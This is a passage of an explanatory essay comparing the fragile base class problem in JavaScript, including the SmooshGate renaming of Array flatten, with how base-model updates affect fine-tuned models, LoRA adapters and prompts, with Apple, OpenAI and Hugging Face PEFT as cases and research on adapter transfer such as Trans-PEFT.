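A copy may still share data with the original, because the usual JavaScript commands copy only the top level of an object. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Objects* gives the example of two light switches cloned from a prototype whose `meta` property is a small object containing a name. Both clones receive a reference to the same inner object, so changing the name inside `meta` for one switch also changes it for the other. Replacing the whole of `meta` for one switch affects only that switch. In the payroll example, `copied` was safe because the revisions replaced the entire `yearlyPay` method. If the method had looked up the number of months in a shared inner object, changing the number there would have affected the copy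 too.

### Do prototypes avoid the problem?

List Apart's *Prototypal Object-Oriented Programming using JavaScript* makes the claim most directly, saying that because prototypes are dynamic, "you don't even run into the problems with inheritance" described in *Design Patterns*, a standard textbook on object-oriented programming. But the article also explains that changing a prototype at runtime affects every object that uses it. That effect is what causes the fragile base class problem. Being able to change a prototype quickly does help repair a break once somebody has noticed it.

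In *The Two Pillars of JavaScript*, Elliott argues from experience that small changes to a class break things that should be unrelated. Such breakage once contributed to a rewrite that delayed a product by a year. Elliott reports never having seen these problems in a modern code base that avoids class inheritance altogether. This may well be true, but such a code base can also avoid delegation, in which an object keeps a live link to its prototype. Several of the alternatives Elliott recommends do avoid it: separate modules, functions that build objects from scratch, and copying properties from one object to another. The absence of problems with these alternatives wouldn't show that delegation is safe.

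The O'Reilly chapter comes from Elliott's own book, so it isn't independent evidence. It calls class inheritance brittle and tightly coupled, and suggests that JavaScript objects share public methods through a link but copy any data they can't safely share. Copying the data prevents a common bug caused by delegation. In an example from A List Apart, two cats each have one kitten, but both appear to have two because the list of offspring is in their shared prototype. Giving each cat its own list fixes this. But objects still share methods through the link, and the commission was lost because a method was revised.

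Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "delegation". O'Reilly's *Understanding Prototypal Inheritance* says that good design books recommend delegation over inheritance, and that prototype-based languages follow this advice. But the advice in *Design Patterns*, as Elliott quotes it, is to "favor object composition over class inheritance". A prototype link isn't composition, because self-calls come back to the overriding object, as they did for the dashed turtle. It therefore doesn't give the protection that composition does.

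The same O'Reilly page objects that a class cannot change its parent. JavaScript is more flexible because a program can replace an object's prototype while running, as MDN's *Inheritance and the prototype chain* notes. A developer can therefore switch to another prototype after a bad revision, but someone still has to notice the problem first.

Not everyone who works with prototypes makes the claim. The developer's post *First-Class Delegation Links* (2017) says that delegation has the same fault as class inheritance, because the child has no control over what it inherits from its parent. It calls copying safe but tedious, and proposes that each object choose which of its parent's properties to link to. That should keep the child from inheriting methods added to the parent later, unless it chooses to link to them. It's less clear that this would help with `yearlyPay`, since `linked` would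 presumably have chosen to link to it.

So the claim holds for prototypes that programmers copy, with the reservation about inner objects, and fails for JavaScript's built-in inheritance. None of these papers counts actual breaks, so there is no good evidence on whether they are more or less frequent than with classes.

### The array method that removed a weather forecast

In 2018, adding a single method to a prototype broke a working website. Every JavaScript array, an ordered list of values, inherits its methods from an object called `Array.prototype`. The browser supplies this object, and all the scripts on a page that use ordinary arrays share it. TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, was considering a new array method, `flatten`, which replaces each list inside a list with its items, so that `[1, [2, [3]]]` becomes `[1, 2, [3]]`. By November 2017 the proposal had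 reached stage 3 of a process that runs from stage 0 to stage 4. Browser makers can start to implement a proposal at stage 3.

An older library called MooTools already had a `flatten`. Many sites had used MooTools in earlier years and still depended on it. When a page loaded the library, it added its own method to the browser's shared object:

```javascript
Array.prototype.flatten = /* MooTools' own version */;
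```

This version differed from the proposed standard, but that did no harm. According to Chrome for Developers' *SmooshGate FAQ*, MooTools would simply overwrite the browser's method with its own, and sites that relied on the MooTools version would keep getting it. The trouble came from a loop that ran afterwards. MooTools also had a type of object called `Elements`, for handling parts of a web page, and gave it the same custom methods by copying them:

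```javascript
for (var key in Array.prototype) {
  Elements.prototype[key] = Array.prototype[key];
}
```

A loop of this form visits only properties that are enumerable. Every property in JavaScript has a hidden setting that determines whether such loops include it. A property that a script creates by ordinary assignment is enumerable, while the browser's built-in array methods, such as `sort`, are not. If a script assigns a new value to an existing property, the value changes but the setting stays as it was. The same two pieces of MooTools code therefore had different results in different browsers:

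| | Browser without `flatten` | Browser with a built-in `flatten` |
|---|---|---|
| **Before MooTools loads** | No such property | Exists, not enumerable |
| **MooTools assigns its version** | New property, enumerable | New value, still not enumerable |
| **The loop runs** | Copies `flatten` to `Elements` | Skips `flatten` |
| **Arrays have** | MooTools' `flatten` | MooTools' `flatten` |
| **`Elements` objects have** | MooTools' `flatten` | No `flatten` |

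Any code that called `flatten` on an `Elements` object would now fail. In March 2018 this happened in Nightly, the test version of Mozilla's Firefox browser, where the 14-day weather forecast disappeared from the German site wetteronline.de. Wisniewski reported the fault to Mozilla in *Implementing array.prototype.flatten broke MooTools' version of it* and found that it seemed to affect MooTools up to its latest release. Nobody in the discussion knew how many other sites had the same problem, though one participant thought it was probably more than one. Ordinary Firefox releases didn't yet include the method, so there was time to decide what to do.

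JavaScript raises an error when code calls a missing method, so this break wasn't quite silent. But the error occurs in a visitor's browser, where the site's owner may never see it.

The break affected the copy because MooTools made it anew each time a page loaded, from whatever `Array.prototype` the visitor's browser supplied. A copy protects only against changes made to the original after the copying. If a program copies the original again at every start, it picks up any new version the next time it starts.

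The browser makers caused the break by adding a method. They didn't change an existing one, and no self-call was involved. Method capture can also make an addition harmful, but there the base class starts calling a subclass method that happens to have the same name. Here the MooTools version of `flatten` worked wherever it was present. MooTools relied on a side effect of creating a property that didn't exist before, and no reasonable test of the new `flatten` on ordinary arrays would have revealed this dependence.

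### Why the committee renamed the method

One possible remedy was to make the built-in `flatten` enumerable, so that the MooTools loop would copy it. According to Chrome for Developers, this would probably have made things worse. Some sites use the same kind of loop to go through an array's items, a bad but common enough practice, and each of those loops would have had one extra iteration, for the `flatten` property.

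MooTools could also have released a corrected version, but it would have helped only the sites that installed it. Somebody would have had to identify all the affected sites, find their owners and persuade them to update, and many of the sites were old and probably unmaintained. Chrome for Developers estimated that this process would take years at best.

Some people wanted to add `flatten` anyway and let the old sites break. Others objected on the principle of "don't break the web", which says that a new browser feature should not stop existing sites from working. Chrome for Developers gives the example of the website for the film *Space Jam*, which went online in 1996 and still worked the same way 22 years later. The argument for the principle is partly that breaking a page is unfair to its visitors, who have never heard of MooTools, and partly commercial. If a page works in one browser and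 fails in another, people switch, so browser makers refuse to ship a feature once they know that it breaks sites.

The method still needed a name. The proposal's author jokingly suggested `smoosh`, and enough people took this seriously that the episode became known as SmooshGate. TC39 never discussed `smoosh` at a meeting, and in May 2018 it chose `flat`. Browser makers followed quickly. *Rename Array#flatten to flat* (Suzuki, 2018) made the change in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, on May 26. The method shipped in Chrome 69. According to *Don’t break the Web*, a developer's history of the case, the proposal reached its final stage in January 2019.

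MooTools was also at fault, because it had modified an object that belonged to the browser and that any other script on the page might use. Chrome for Developers draws the lesson "Don't modify objects you don't own!" Wisniewski noted that earlier additions to arrays had also broken MooTools, and TC39 had already renamed a planned `contains` method to `includes` because of a conflict with old libraries. One participant in the Firefox discussion wondered whether the committee would have to give way every time MooTools already used a name.

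Still, extending built-in prototypes had been a popular technique, and A List Apart recommends it for adding standard methods that old browsers lack, such as `indexOf`, after checking that `Array.prototype` doesn't already have them. This is fairly safe when the standard has settled how a method behaves. The same check wouldn't have prevented the MooTools problem. If a browser had a built-in `flatten`, MooTools wouldn't have added its own, the loop would still have skipped the built-in one, and arrays would have had the standard's version instead of the one that MooTools users expected.

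Renaming the method kept the disruption upstream, where it was small. The committee lost a couple of months and a slightly clearer name, and a few browser engineers had to edit code that no ordinary user had received yet. The rename protected an unknown number of sites, none of which could have kept the old `Array.prototype`, because a site can't choose which browser version its visitors use. The committee was also lucky in its timing. If the fault had surfaced a year after `flatten` reached regular browsers, new sites would have depended on that name, and removing it would have broken them instead.

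Browser makers have sometimes removed features, including `<applet>` and `<keygen>`, two old elements of web pages, and the `showModalDialog` command. Before a removal, they collect usage data from browsers to estimate how many pages would behave differently, and they go ahead only if the feature is very rarely used, insecure enough or harmful to users. They still don't have a list of the pages that depend on it.

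## Which fine-tuned models, adapters and prompts does a base model update reach?

Whether an update reaches a derived AI system depends on who holds the base model and on whether the system contains a copy of the base or only a link to it. A company that has downloaded a base model can keep the old weights for as long as it likes, whereas a website has to use the version of `Array.prototype` that each visitor's browser supplies.

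| Derived system | Link to the base model | Does an upstream update reach it? | Silent or loud? | Who can prevent the break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully fine-tuned weights, or a merged adapter, in the developer's own hands** | None: it is a copy | No | Neither, but old faults remain | The developer, by keeping the files |
| **Fine-tuned model on a provider's servers** | Tied to one snapshot | No, until the provider retires the snapshot | Loud | The provider |
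| **Separate adapter that finds its base by name** | A link, renewed at each loading | Yes, if the weights under that name change or someone loads the adapter onto another model | Silent if the matrices have the same shape, otherwise loud | The developer |
| **Separate adapter that works only with an identical base** | A link with a check | Yes, at every update | Loud for the app, possibly silent for its users | The provider; the developer can only retrain |
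| **Prompt sent to a snapshot** | A fixed name | No, until the provider retires the snapshot | Loud | The provider |
| **Prompt sent to an alias** | A live link | Yes, at the next request | Silent | The developer, if the provider also offers a snapshot |

Full fine-tuning, the simplest case, produces a complete set of weights, so the insurer could delete the base model afterwards and its claims sorter would still work. The sorter is like the `copied` object in the payroll example, which kept multiplying by 11 after someone repaired the original. If the old base model confused two kinds of policy, the sorter may keep confusing them until somebody trains a new sorter.

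A fine-tuned model with its own copy of the weights can still share a tokenizer with the base model. The tokenizer is the component that cuts text into pieces and turns them into numbers. If the insurer's program fetches the tokenizer from the base model's online folder each time it starts, a change there reaches the fine-tuned model. The two light switches had the same weakness because they shared an inner `meta` object.

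A prompt sent to an alias is at the other extreme. The insurer may control the prompt's text, but the provider chooses the model that processes it. Adapters are harder to classify because whether an update reaches one depends on what the adapter's files record about the base model.

### What an adapter records about its base

Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, also publishes PEFT, a library for training and loading adapters. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, saving an adapter with PEFT produces three files: the adapter's weights, a configuration file and a description for human readers. The weights file contains none of the base model's weights, so a program that loads the adapter has to get the base model separately.

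The connection to the base is in the configuration file. Reduced to the lines that matter here, the insurer's might look like this:

```json
{
  "base_model_name_or_path": "some-lab/general-model",
  "revision": null,
  "peft_type": "LORA",
  "r": 8,
  "target_modules": ["query", "value"]
}
```

Hugging Face stores models in folders with a version history. `main` normally refers to the latest version, and every earlier version has its own identifier. A developer can pin a dependency, or fix it to one exact version, by entering that identifier under `revision`. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, this setting is optional in PEFT, and an adapter saved without it loads the `main` revision of its base model. Both sample configurations in the description of the adapter file format set `revision` to `null`.

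Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a program that reads the base model's name from the configuration file, loads that model and puts the adapter on top. These steps don't include a check that the weights are the ones the developer used in training. If the owner of `some-lab/general-model` uploads new weights to `main`, the program can therefore put the insurer's adapter on them the next time it starts. The MooTools library similarly made a fresh copy of the array methods at every page load. Two of the insurer's servers with identical files could give different answers if one started before the upload and the other after it.

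A LoRA adapter's file doesn't have to contain the base model's name. It needs only the adapter's type and the list of layers it attaches to, though Hugging Face recommends recording more. If a developer trains from a folder on a local disk, the file may contain that folder's path instead of a name, and the path is of little use to anyone else. A program can also load an adapter onto any suitable model already in memory, in which case the programmer supplies the base.

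That last route is probably the more common way an old adapter ends up on new weights. Developers usually publish a new generation of a model, with different layers or a different vocabulary, under a new name. Hugging Face's examples include both `google/gemma-7b` and `google/gemma-2-2b`, and an adapter for one is not automatically linked to the other, so someone has to decide to try the old adapter on the newer model. If the matrices differ in size, the attempt fails with an error. A refresh that changes the weights but keeps the architecture also keeps the sizes the same, so the adapter loads and runs, with whatever loss of accuracy the change causes.

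By default, a base model update can thus silently break a PEFT adapter, but the adapter's developer can remove most of this risk by filling in one line and keeping a copy of the base. The developer can also merge the adapter into the base and store the result, which upstream updates then can't affect. The merged file is much larger than the adapter, however, and the developer loses the option of removing the adapter.

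### Apple's adapters

Apple made the opposite choice and allowed an adapter to run only on the base model it was made for. Devices that support Apple's AI features contain a language model that many apps share. With version 26 of its operating systems, Apple let developers train LoRA adapters for this model, so that an app could have a specialised version by adding an adapter of about 160 megabytes instead of a whole model of its own.

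Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for training adapters that came with the files of one version of the on-device model. An app that supported people on different versions of the operating system needed a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit. Apple warned that adapters had steep requirements, including retraining for system updates, and told developers to get what they could from prompts first. It suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and over 5,000 for a complex one, plus an evaluation that the developer could repeat for every model version. Developers could presumably reuse the examples, but they had to repeat the training and evaluation.

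Apple enforced the rule with a signature, a 40-character code for the base model that the toolkit wrote into each adapter. When an app tried to load an adapter, the system compared this code with that of the installed model and returned a `compatibleAdapterNotFound` error if they differed. In August 2025, developers found that adapters they had trained with a beta version of the toolkit would not load on the fourth beta of macOS 26, although training had gone normally. The toolkit contained an older base model than the macOS beta did, so the codes didn't match. Replacing the code in the file wouldn't have retrained the adapter for the newer model.

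The check establishes only whether the two base models are identical, so an update would disable an adapter even if it left every answer of the adapted model unchanged. The error also didn't always indicate a mismatch. In the forum thread *Adapter Problem*, a developer reported getting it for an adapter downloaded through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions of apps, although the same adapter worked when loaded from a file on a real device.

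A mismatch raised a clear error that the developer's code could detect, but the person using the app might not notice anything wrong. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a set of third-party notes for developers, describes falling back to the base model as the expected behaviour when an operating system update arrives before a retrained adapter. If a travel app relied on an adapter trained to write in a certain format or follow a certain policy, its users would then get the general model's answers, with no error on the screen. The developer would know only if the app reported the error back.

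The developer could not prevent this by pinning the model version, because people update their phones when they like, and the update replaces the shared model for every app at once. At most, a developer could have the next adapter ready in time, and that depended on Apple publishing the next toolkit.

Apple didn't publish an adapter training toolkit for OS 27. When a developer asked about an updated toolkit in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* in June 2026, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apple's download page now lists toolkit version 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with OS 27 and later. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer directed developers to a different framework, Core AI, for customisation. Developers whose apps depend on an adapter therefore can't retrain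 it for OS 27.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned models

OpenAI's customers could fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They uploaded examples, OpenAI trained the model, and they received the name of the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the example `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH`, in which `gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14` is the base snapshot. If OpenAI released a better small model, this one stayed the same. Moving to a newer base required another training job, which produced a model with a different name. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI stores a complete set of weights for each customer or an adapter on a shared base, but the difference hardly matters as long as the base snapshot stays the same.

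The snapshot this arrangement depends on won't stay available forever. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding down fine-tuning, less than two years after *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced it for what was then its main model. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

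OpenAI's wording left some doubt about when fine-tuned models would be shut down. It promised to keep them available until their base models were "deprecated", but it defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out that fine-tuned models were still running in October, although OpenAI had deprecated their base models in April. OpenAI's list of deprecations, as of mid-November, is clearer, since it puts fine-tuned versions of the listed models on the same shutdown schedule as their base models.

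The schedules look like this:

| Fine-tuned versions of | Scheduled shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, babbage-002, davinci-002 | October 23, 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini |
| GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 | gpt-5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | gpt-5.4-nano |
| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | gpt-5.6-terra |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | gpt-6-luna |

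The October dates and replacements come from the August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. By mid-November the page no longer listed these models among upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI presumably shut them down as planned.

Ordinary customers apparently could not fine-tune any of the replacements. In June, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for training on examples of correct answers. Customers who moved to a suggested replacement therefore got a general model and had to reproduce the specialised behaviour with a prompt. By contrast, when OpenAI shut down an earlier group of fine-tuned models in January 2024, customers could train new ones on the recommended successors.

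A customer could instead have retrained on a base that OpenAI still supported. On October 7, Digital Matters counted roughly ten weeks to do this, from the October shutdown to the end of training in January. A week later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on January 14, so a model trained on the last permitted day will be usable for eight days. These four families also seem to be the last with fine-tuned versions. In a list of surviving models that a developer posted in July, in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, only these four are marked as having them.

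OpenAI also gave only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown. When the wind-down became known in May, a participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months. That was reasonable, because OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Switching to a recommended replacement, gpt-5.4-nano, gave teams little extra time. OpenAI announced on October 1 that it would shut that model down on April 1, 2027, so a team that switched to it on October 23 would have to move again within about five months.

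Retiring a fine-tuned model together with its base is a commercial decision more than a technical necessity. OpenAI shut down an early snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 and told customers that models they had already fine-tuned from it would not be affected. It later scheduled babbage-002 and davinci-002 to stop on September 28, 2026, and their fine-tuned versions to stop 25 days later. So it could keep a fine-tuned model running after withdrawing the base from sale. Running many old models on expensive hardware for a dwindling number of customers must be costly, which gives a company reason to stop. Customers can't run the models themselves, because the weights never leave OpenAI's servers.

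### Retirement and silent change

Neither Apple nor OpenAI ran an old fine-tuned model on new base weights. Apple's signature check blocked this, and OpenAI tied each fine-tuned model to a dated snapshot. In both cases the derived model behaved as it had in testing until it stopped working altogether. When a provider ties a derived model to one base, the usual failure is therefore retirement, which comes with a date and an error message. Failure is more likely to be silent when the link is loose, as with a prompt sent to an alias or an adapter that finds its base by name. This evidence covers only two companies, and outsiders would struggle to notice if a provider moved its customers' adapters to a refreshed base without telling them. But Apple's and OpenAI's reasons for avoiding this probably apply to other providers, because a provider that changes the base is also responsible for how its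 customers' adapters then behave.

Retiring a model can still lead to a silent break when its replacement goes in. Suppose the insurer's claims sorter was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. On October 23 its requests begin to fail, and everyone notices. By the afternoon somebody has written a prompt for gpt-5.4-nano, the errors stop, and claims are moving again. The new system returns the same permitted categories, but it may put some claims in a different one, and the insurer can't tell from the outage which claims those are. It also can't run the old system any more to fill in the missing half of the two-by-two table of old and new answers. Unless it saved the old answers, it can't count the negative flips.

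### How much is a set of weights like a base class?

An adapter resembles a subclass more closely than one might expect from two such different kinds of software. `Salesperson` could have calculated its pay by asking the base class for the salary and adding the commission:

```python
class Salesperson(Employee):
    def pay(self):
        return super().pay() + 500
```

An adapted layer does much the same when it computes Wx + BAx, where BA is a correction fitted to one particular W. If `Employee` began to return a yearly salary, adding one month's commission would no longer make sense, but Python would still do the addition without raising an error.

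Adapted models have a rough counterpart to the self-call. If an adapter is attached to layer 11, the base model's layer 12 receives layer 11's output after the adapter has changed it, much as `payslip` prints the figure from an overriding `pay`. The base model's developer tests a new layer 12 with the new layer 11, and has no reason to test it with the insurer's adapter in between. An update can therefore improve the base model even though the new layer 12 handles the adapted output badly.

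`CountingBag` overrides two methods with known names and jobs, and when the count fails, a programmer can trace the calls to the line responsible. A language model's weights aren't divided into methods. PEFT does let a developer retrain a whole layer and store it with the adapter to replace the base's layer, which is close to an override, but nobody wrote down what the original layer was supposed to do. A refresh may also change most of the weights at once, whereas a revision of `Bag` changes one method. A reuse contract, the list of which methods call which, would be useless here because nearly every layer affects nearly every answer, so the tool would report a conflict between every update and every adapter.

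Model weights also have no equivalent of private data. The author of a base class can stop subclasses from using its data directly, but an adapter has to attach to matrices deep inside the model, which the next round of training will alter. In this respect it is closer to the compiled C++ program that looked for a commission at byte 8. The adapter's matrix A multiplies each number in the list x by weights learned when that position carried a certain kind of information. A base model trained from scratch may carry something else there, while one trained further from the old weights will probably keep more of the old arrangement. Recompiling the C++ program restores the correct positions exactly, but an adapter has no equivalent fix, and retraining it requires the old examples and a new round of tests.

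Prompts avoid this problem because they use only the model's input and output text, much as the wrapped version of `CountingBag` used only the public methods of the `Bag` inside it. Wrapping worked because `addAll` is guaranteed to put every item in the bag, however it is implemented. The text a model returns for a given prompt has no such guarantee. So composition, the standard remedy for fragile base classes, protects a prompt from changes in the model's internal structure but not from changes in its answers.

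The lack of a specification is the most serious difference, and a useful one would be hard to write. A specification that allowed a language model to return any text would make every update count as safe, so a proof of safety would be useless, while one that required exactly the old answers would rule out almost every update, including those that correct mistakes. A list of required answers to known questions, such as the insurer's hundred claims, is a compromise, but it covers only those questions. The second condition of Mikhajlov and Sekerinski's flexibility property, that the subclass must be able to stand in for the base class, fails for a different reason. A claims sorter that returns only categories can't stand in for a general language model and isn't meant to.

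All this weakens the comparison as an explanation. A programmer can trace the mechanism of the fragile base class problem in a dozen lines of code, but a language model has at best a loose equivalent spread over billions of numbers. The problem is also worse for people who depend on a base model, because private data, closed methods, contracts and proofs all rely on features that weights don't have. The gap is perhaps smaller in practice than in theory, because most real base classes have no exact specification either, as Ruby and Leavens observed, and their users also rely on tests. But a program's tests can concentrate on the methods that a revision changed, while a new set of weights may alter any answer.

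The missing specification also helps to explain why Apple's check was so strict. A looser check would have had to accept harmless updates and reject harmful ones, which requires some statement of what an adapter needs from its base. Apple's check needed no such statement because it only compared two signatures. It reliably prevented an old adapter from running on new weights, but it also meant that every new version of the model disabled every existing adapter.

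## What happens when an old adapter runs on a new base model?

Apple's signature check stopped old adapters from running on new weights. Without such a check, an old adapter will load and run on any updated base model whose matrices have kept their sizes. Researchers call this direct transfer because nobody retrains the adapter. In some experiments adapters lost half their accuracy, and in others they did about as well as newly trained ones. A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how an adapter can fail even when the matrix sizes match.

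### Two hidden units that swap places

This illustrative model takes one number, x, and multiplies it by two first-layer weights, 1 and 2. The results are the values of two hidden units, which a user doesn't see. Each value goes through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The model then multiplies the two values by its output weights, 3 and 1, and adds the products. If x is 1, the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

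Suppose the developer releases a new version in which the two hidden units have swapped places. Their weights move with them, so the first-layer weights are now 2 and 1 and the output weights are 1 and 3. The output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1, which is still 5. Both versions return 5x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so no test of the base model alone could tell them apart.

A customer has built an adapter for the old version. It adds 1 to the first of the two first-layer weights. (In LoRA's notation, A is the number 1 and B is a column containing 1 and 0.)

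| | Old base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| **First-layer weights** | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| **Output weights** | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| **Output without the adapter** | 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 | 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 |
| **First-layer weights with the adapter** | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| **Output with the adapter** | 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 |

The adapter adds 1 to the first hidden unit. In the old base model, that unit has an output weight of 3, so the adapter raises the output by 3. In the new base model, the unit's output weight is 1, so the same adapter raises the output by only 1. The customer tested a model that returned 8 and now has one that returns 6, without any error.

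This is the closest parallel to the fragile base class problem. The revised `Bag` behaved exactly like the original until it was combined with `CountingBag`. Similarly, the new base model can replace the old one in any program that uses the base alone, but the derived model breaks because it depended on how the old base computed its answers.

The customer could get the 8 back by adding the 1 to the second weight instead. But they would first have to discover the swap, and comparing the two base models' answers would never reveal it. The swap would be harder to find in a real language model, where a layer has thousands of hidden units.

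### How a refresh unsettles an adapter

In a real update, the developer usually continues training from the old weights, so most hidden units probably keep their positions while their values change by varying amounts. If W′ is the new weights and x′ is the layer's new input, the adapted layer's output changes from Wx + BAx to W′x′ + BAx′.

The correction can go wrong because A and B were fitted to x during training but now multiply x′. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the errors that followed a refresh of the model Qwen3-4B. After the refresh, copied adapters lost 7.2 points of accuracy and gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

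The correction can also be the wrong size even if x stays the same, because it was a correction to Wx and the layer now computes W′x. Suppose the old base returned 5 where the right answer was 8, and the adapter added the missing 3. If the developer improves the base so that it returns 8 by itself, the adapted model returns 11. An update can therefore break an adapter by fixing the fault the adapter corrected. The `Salesperson` class that adds 500 to whatever `Employee` pays would fail in the same way if `Employee` began to include the commission.

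This happens in every adapted layer, and each layer passes its result to the next, so an early mismatch may grow or mostly cancel out. Adding an old BA to a new W is easy, but because of the functions between the layers, the effects of the update and the adapter on the answer don't simply add up. *ReLoRA* (2026) identifies the neglect of this interaction as the main weakness of direct transfer. We can see from the arithmetic why adapters can fail, but not how often or how badly they do.

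### Qwen2 adapters on Qwen2.5

The most detailed test of direct transfer comes from Gu and colleagues. They used pairs of models with the same architecture, in which the newer one was the result of further training. One pair was Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained LoRA adapters on the old model, ran them unchanged on the new one, and compared them with adapters trained on the new model from the start. Seven of their twelve tests gave these accuracies, in per cent:

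| Test | Old adapter, old base | Old adapter, new base | New adapter, new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** (school arithmetic problems) | 80.97 | 40.03 | 84.91 |
| **MATH** (harder mathematics) | 44.10 | 32.08 | 49.32 |
| **HumanEval** (short programs) | 62.80 | 75.61 | 75.00 |
| **MBPP** (short programs) | 68.52 | 69.84 | 71.96 |
| **BoolQ** (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 18.1 | 72.6 |
| **HellaSwag** (choosing a likely continuation) | 93.1 | 35.4 | 94.0 |
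| **ARC-Challenge** (science questions) | 78.8 | 83.8 | 82.3 |

On GSM8K, the old adapter's accuracy fell by about 41 points. At least 41% of all the problems were therefore negative flips, or just over half of those the old system had solved. The true share may be higher, because any problems that went from wrong to right would have offset some of the negative flips.

The average score on eight everyday reasoning tests fell from 84.1% to 69.1%, but nearly all of the drop came from BoolQ and HellaSwag. Scores on the other six fell by just over one point on average, and two of them improved. An insurer whose adapter did a task similar to one of those six might conclude that direct transfer works.

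The BoolQ score of 18.1% is well below the roughly 50% that random yes-or-no answers would get. A model that had merely forgotten what the adapter taught it shouldn't score that low. Most likely, many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise, which may also explain part of the loss on GSM8K. Such failures are easier to notice than wrong answers, because a product that accepts only "yes" or "no" would accept a wrong "yes" but reject a rambling reply, and somebody would see the errors pile up.

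In programming, by contrast, the old adapter scored almost 13 points higher on HumanEval with the new base than with the old one, and slightly higher than an adapter trained on the new base. The gain may have come from a new base that was better at programming, with the adapter adding little or nothing. Gu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the new base without an adapter, so it doesn't show whether the adapter's training transferred. Even with the higher score, there may be negative flips, which are problems the adapter solved on the old base but fails on the new one.

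Another model family showed a similar pattern. Moving adapters from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B lowered accuracy from 74.37% to 39.50% on GSM8K but raised it from 47.56% to 59.76% on HumanEval. The size of the drop also depended on the type of adapter. With DoRA, a popular variant of LoRA, the average on the eight reasoning tests fell from 87.1% to 55.2%, with lower scores on all eight. With an older design that inserts small modules after parts of each layer, the average fell from 86.9% to 76.8%.

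Chance doesn't explain the losses in mathematics, which recurred when Gu and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with three other random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. On the old base, the three adapters scored between 80.67% and 81.43% on GSM8K. On the new base, they scored 34.19%, 37.60% and 41.39%. Adapters that had scored within one point of each other were about seven points apart after the update. More thorough testing on the old base probably would not have shown which adapter would lose the least accuracy on the new one.

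### Training an adapter to survive an update

Gu and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out what the updates had changed. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, followed by a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a function such as a ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The two-unit model above is a small feed-forward part.

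The researchers trained separate LoRA adapters on the old and new versions of Qwen and InternLM with the same mathematics data, then gave both versions the same texts and compared their internal activations. The activations followed similar patterns in the attention layers but differed noticeably in the feed-forward layers. Many feed-forward layers increased the size of the activations in one version and reduced it in the other.

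Earlier research had suggested that a model's feed-forward parts store knowledge. Gu and colleagues concluded that further training mainly rearranges this knowledge within and between layers, and leaves the task-specific patterns in the attention parts largely intact. If so, an adapter that relies on knowledge being stored in a particular place will fail after an update.

Nobody can know in advance where an update will put things. Their method, Trans-PEFT, therefore makes the feed-forward parts unreliable while the adapter is still in training on the old base. If W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices with the adapter's corrections already added, and σ is the function between them, an ordinary feed-forward part computes W₂σ(W₁x). Trans-PEFT disturbs this at random in one of two ways:

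- **Masking:** W₂(m ⊙ σ(W₁x)), where m is a list of ones and zeros. Each hidden value has a probability pᵢ of meeting a zero and disappearing.
- **Dropping:** z · W₂σ(W₁x), where z is 0 with probability p_c and 1 otherwise. A zero removes the whole feed-forward part's contribution for that pass.

The training program draws new random numbers each time. If an adapter puts its whole correction on one hidden unit, that unit will often be missing, so training favours corrections that don't depend on any single place. Masking and dropping stop once training is over, and the adapter then runs normally.

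In the two-unit model, such an adapter could add 0.75 to both weights instead of adding 1 to the first. The old base then gives 3 × 1.75 + 1 × 2.75 = 8, and the new base gives 1 × 2.75 + 3 × 1.75, also 8. This adapter works whichever unit comes first. The subclass that overrides `addAll` with its own loop was safe for a similar reason, because it no longer relied on how the base class implemented the method.

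Trans-PEFT adapters trained on Qwen2 scored 84.61% on GSM8K when run on Qwen2.5. Ordinary adapters moved from Qwen2 scored 40.03%, and adapters trained on Qwen2.5 itself scored 84.91%. On HumanEval, the Trans-PEFT adapters scored 79.27%, higher than both of the others. On BoolQ they recovered only to 63.3%, about ten points short of the original system. Across repeated runs with the training data in different orders, they beat directly transferred adapters by an average of about 17 points for Qwen and 14 for InternLM on the mathematics and programming tests.

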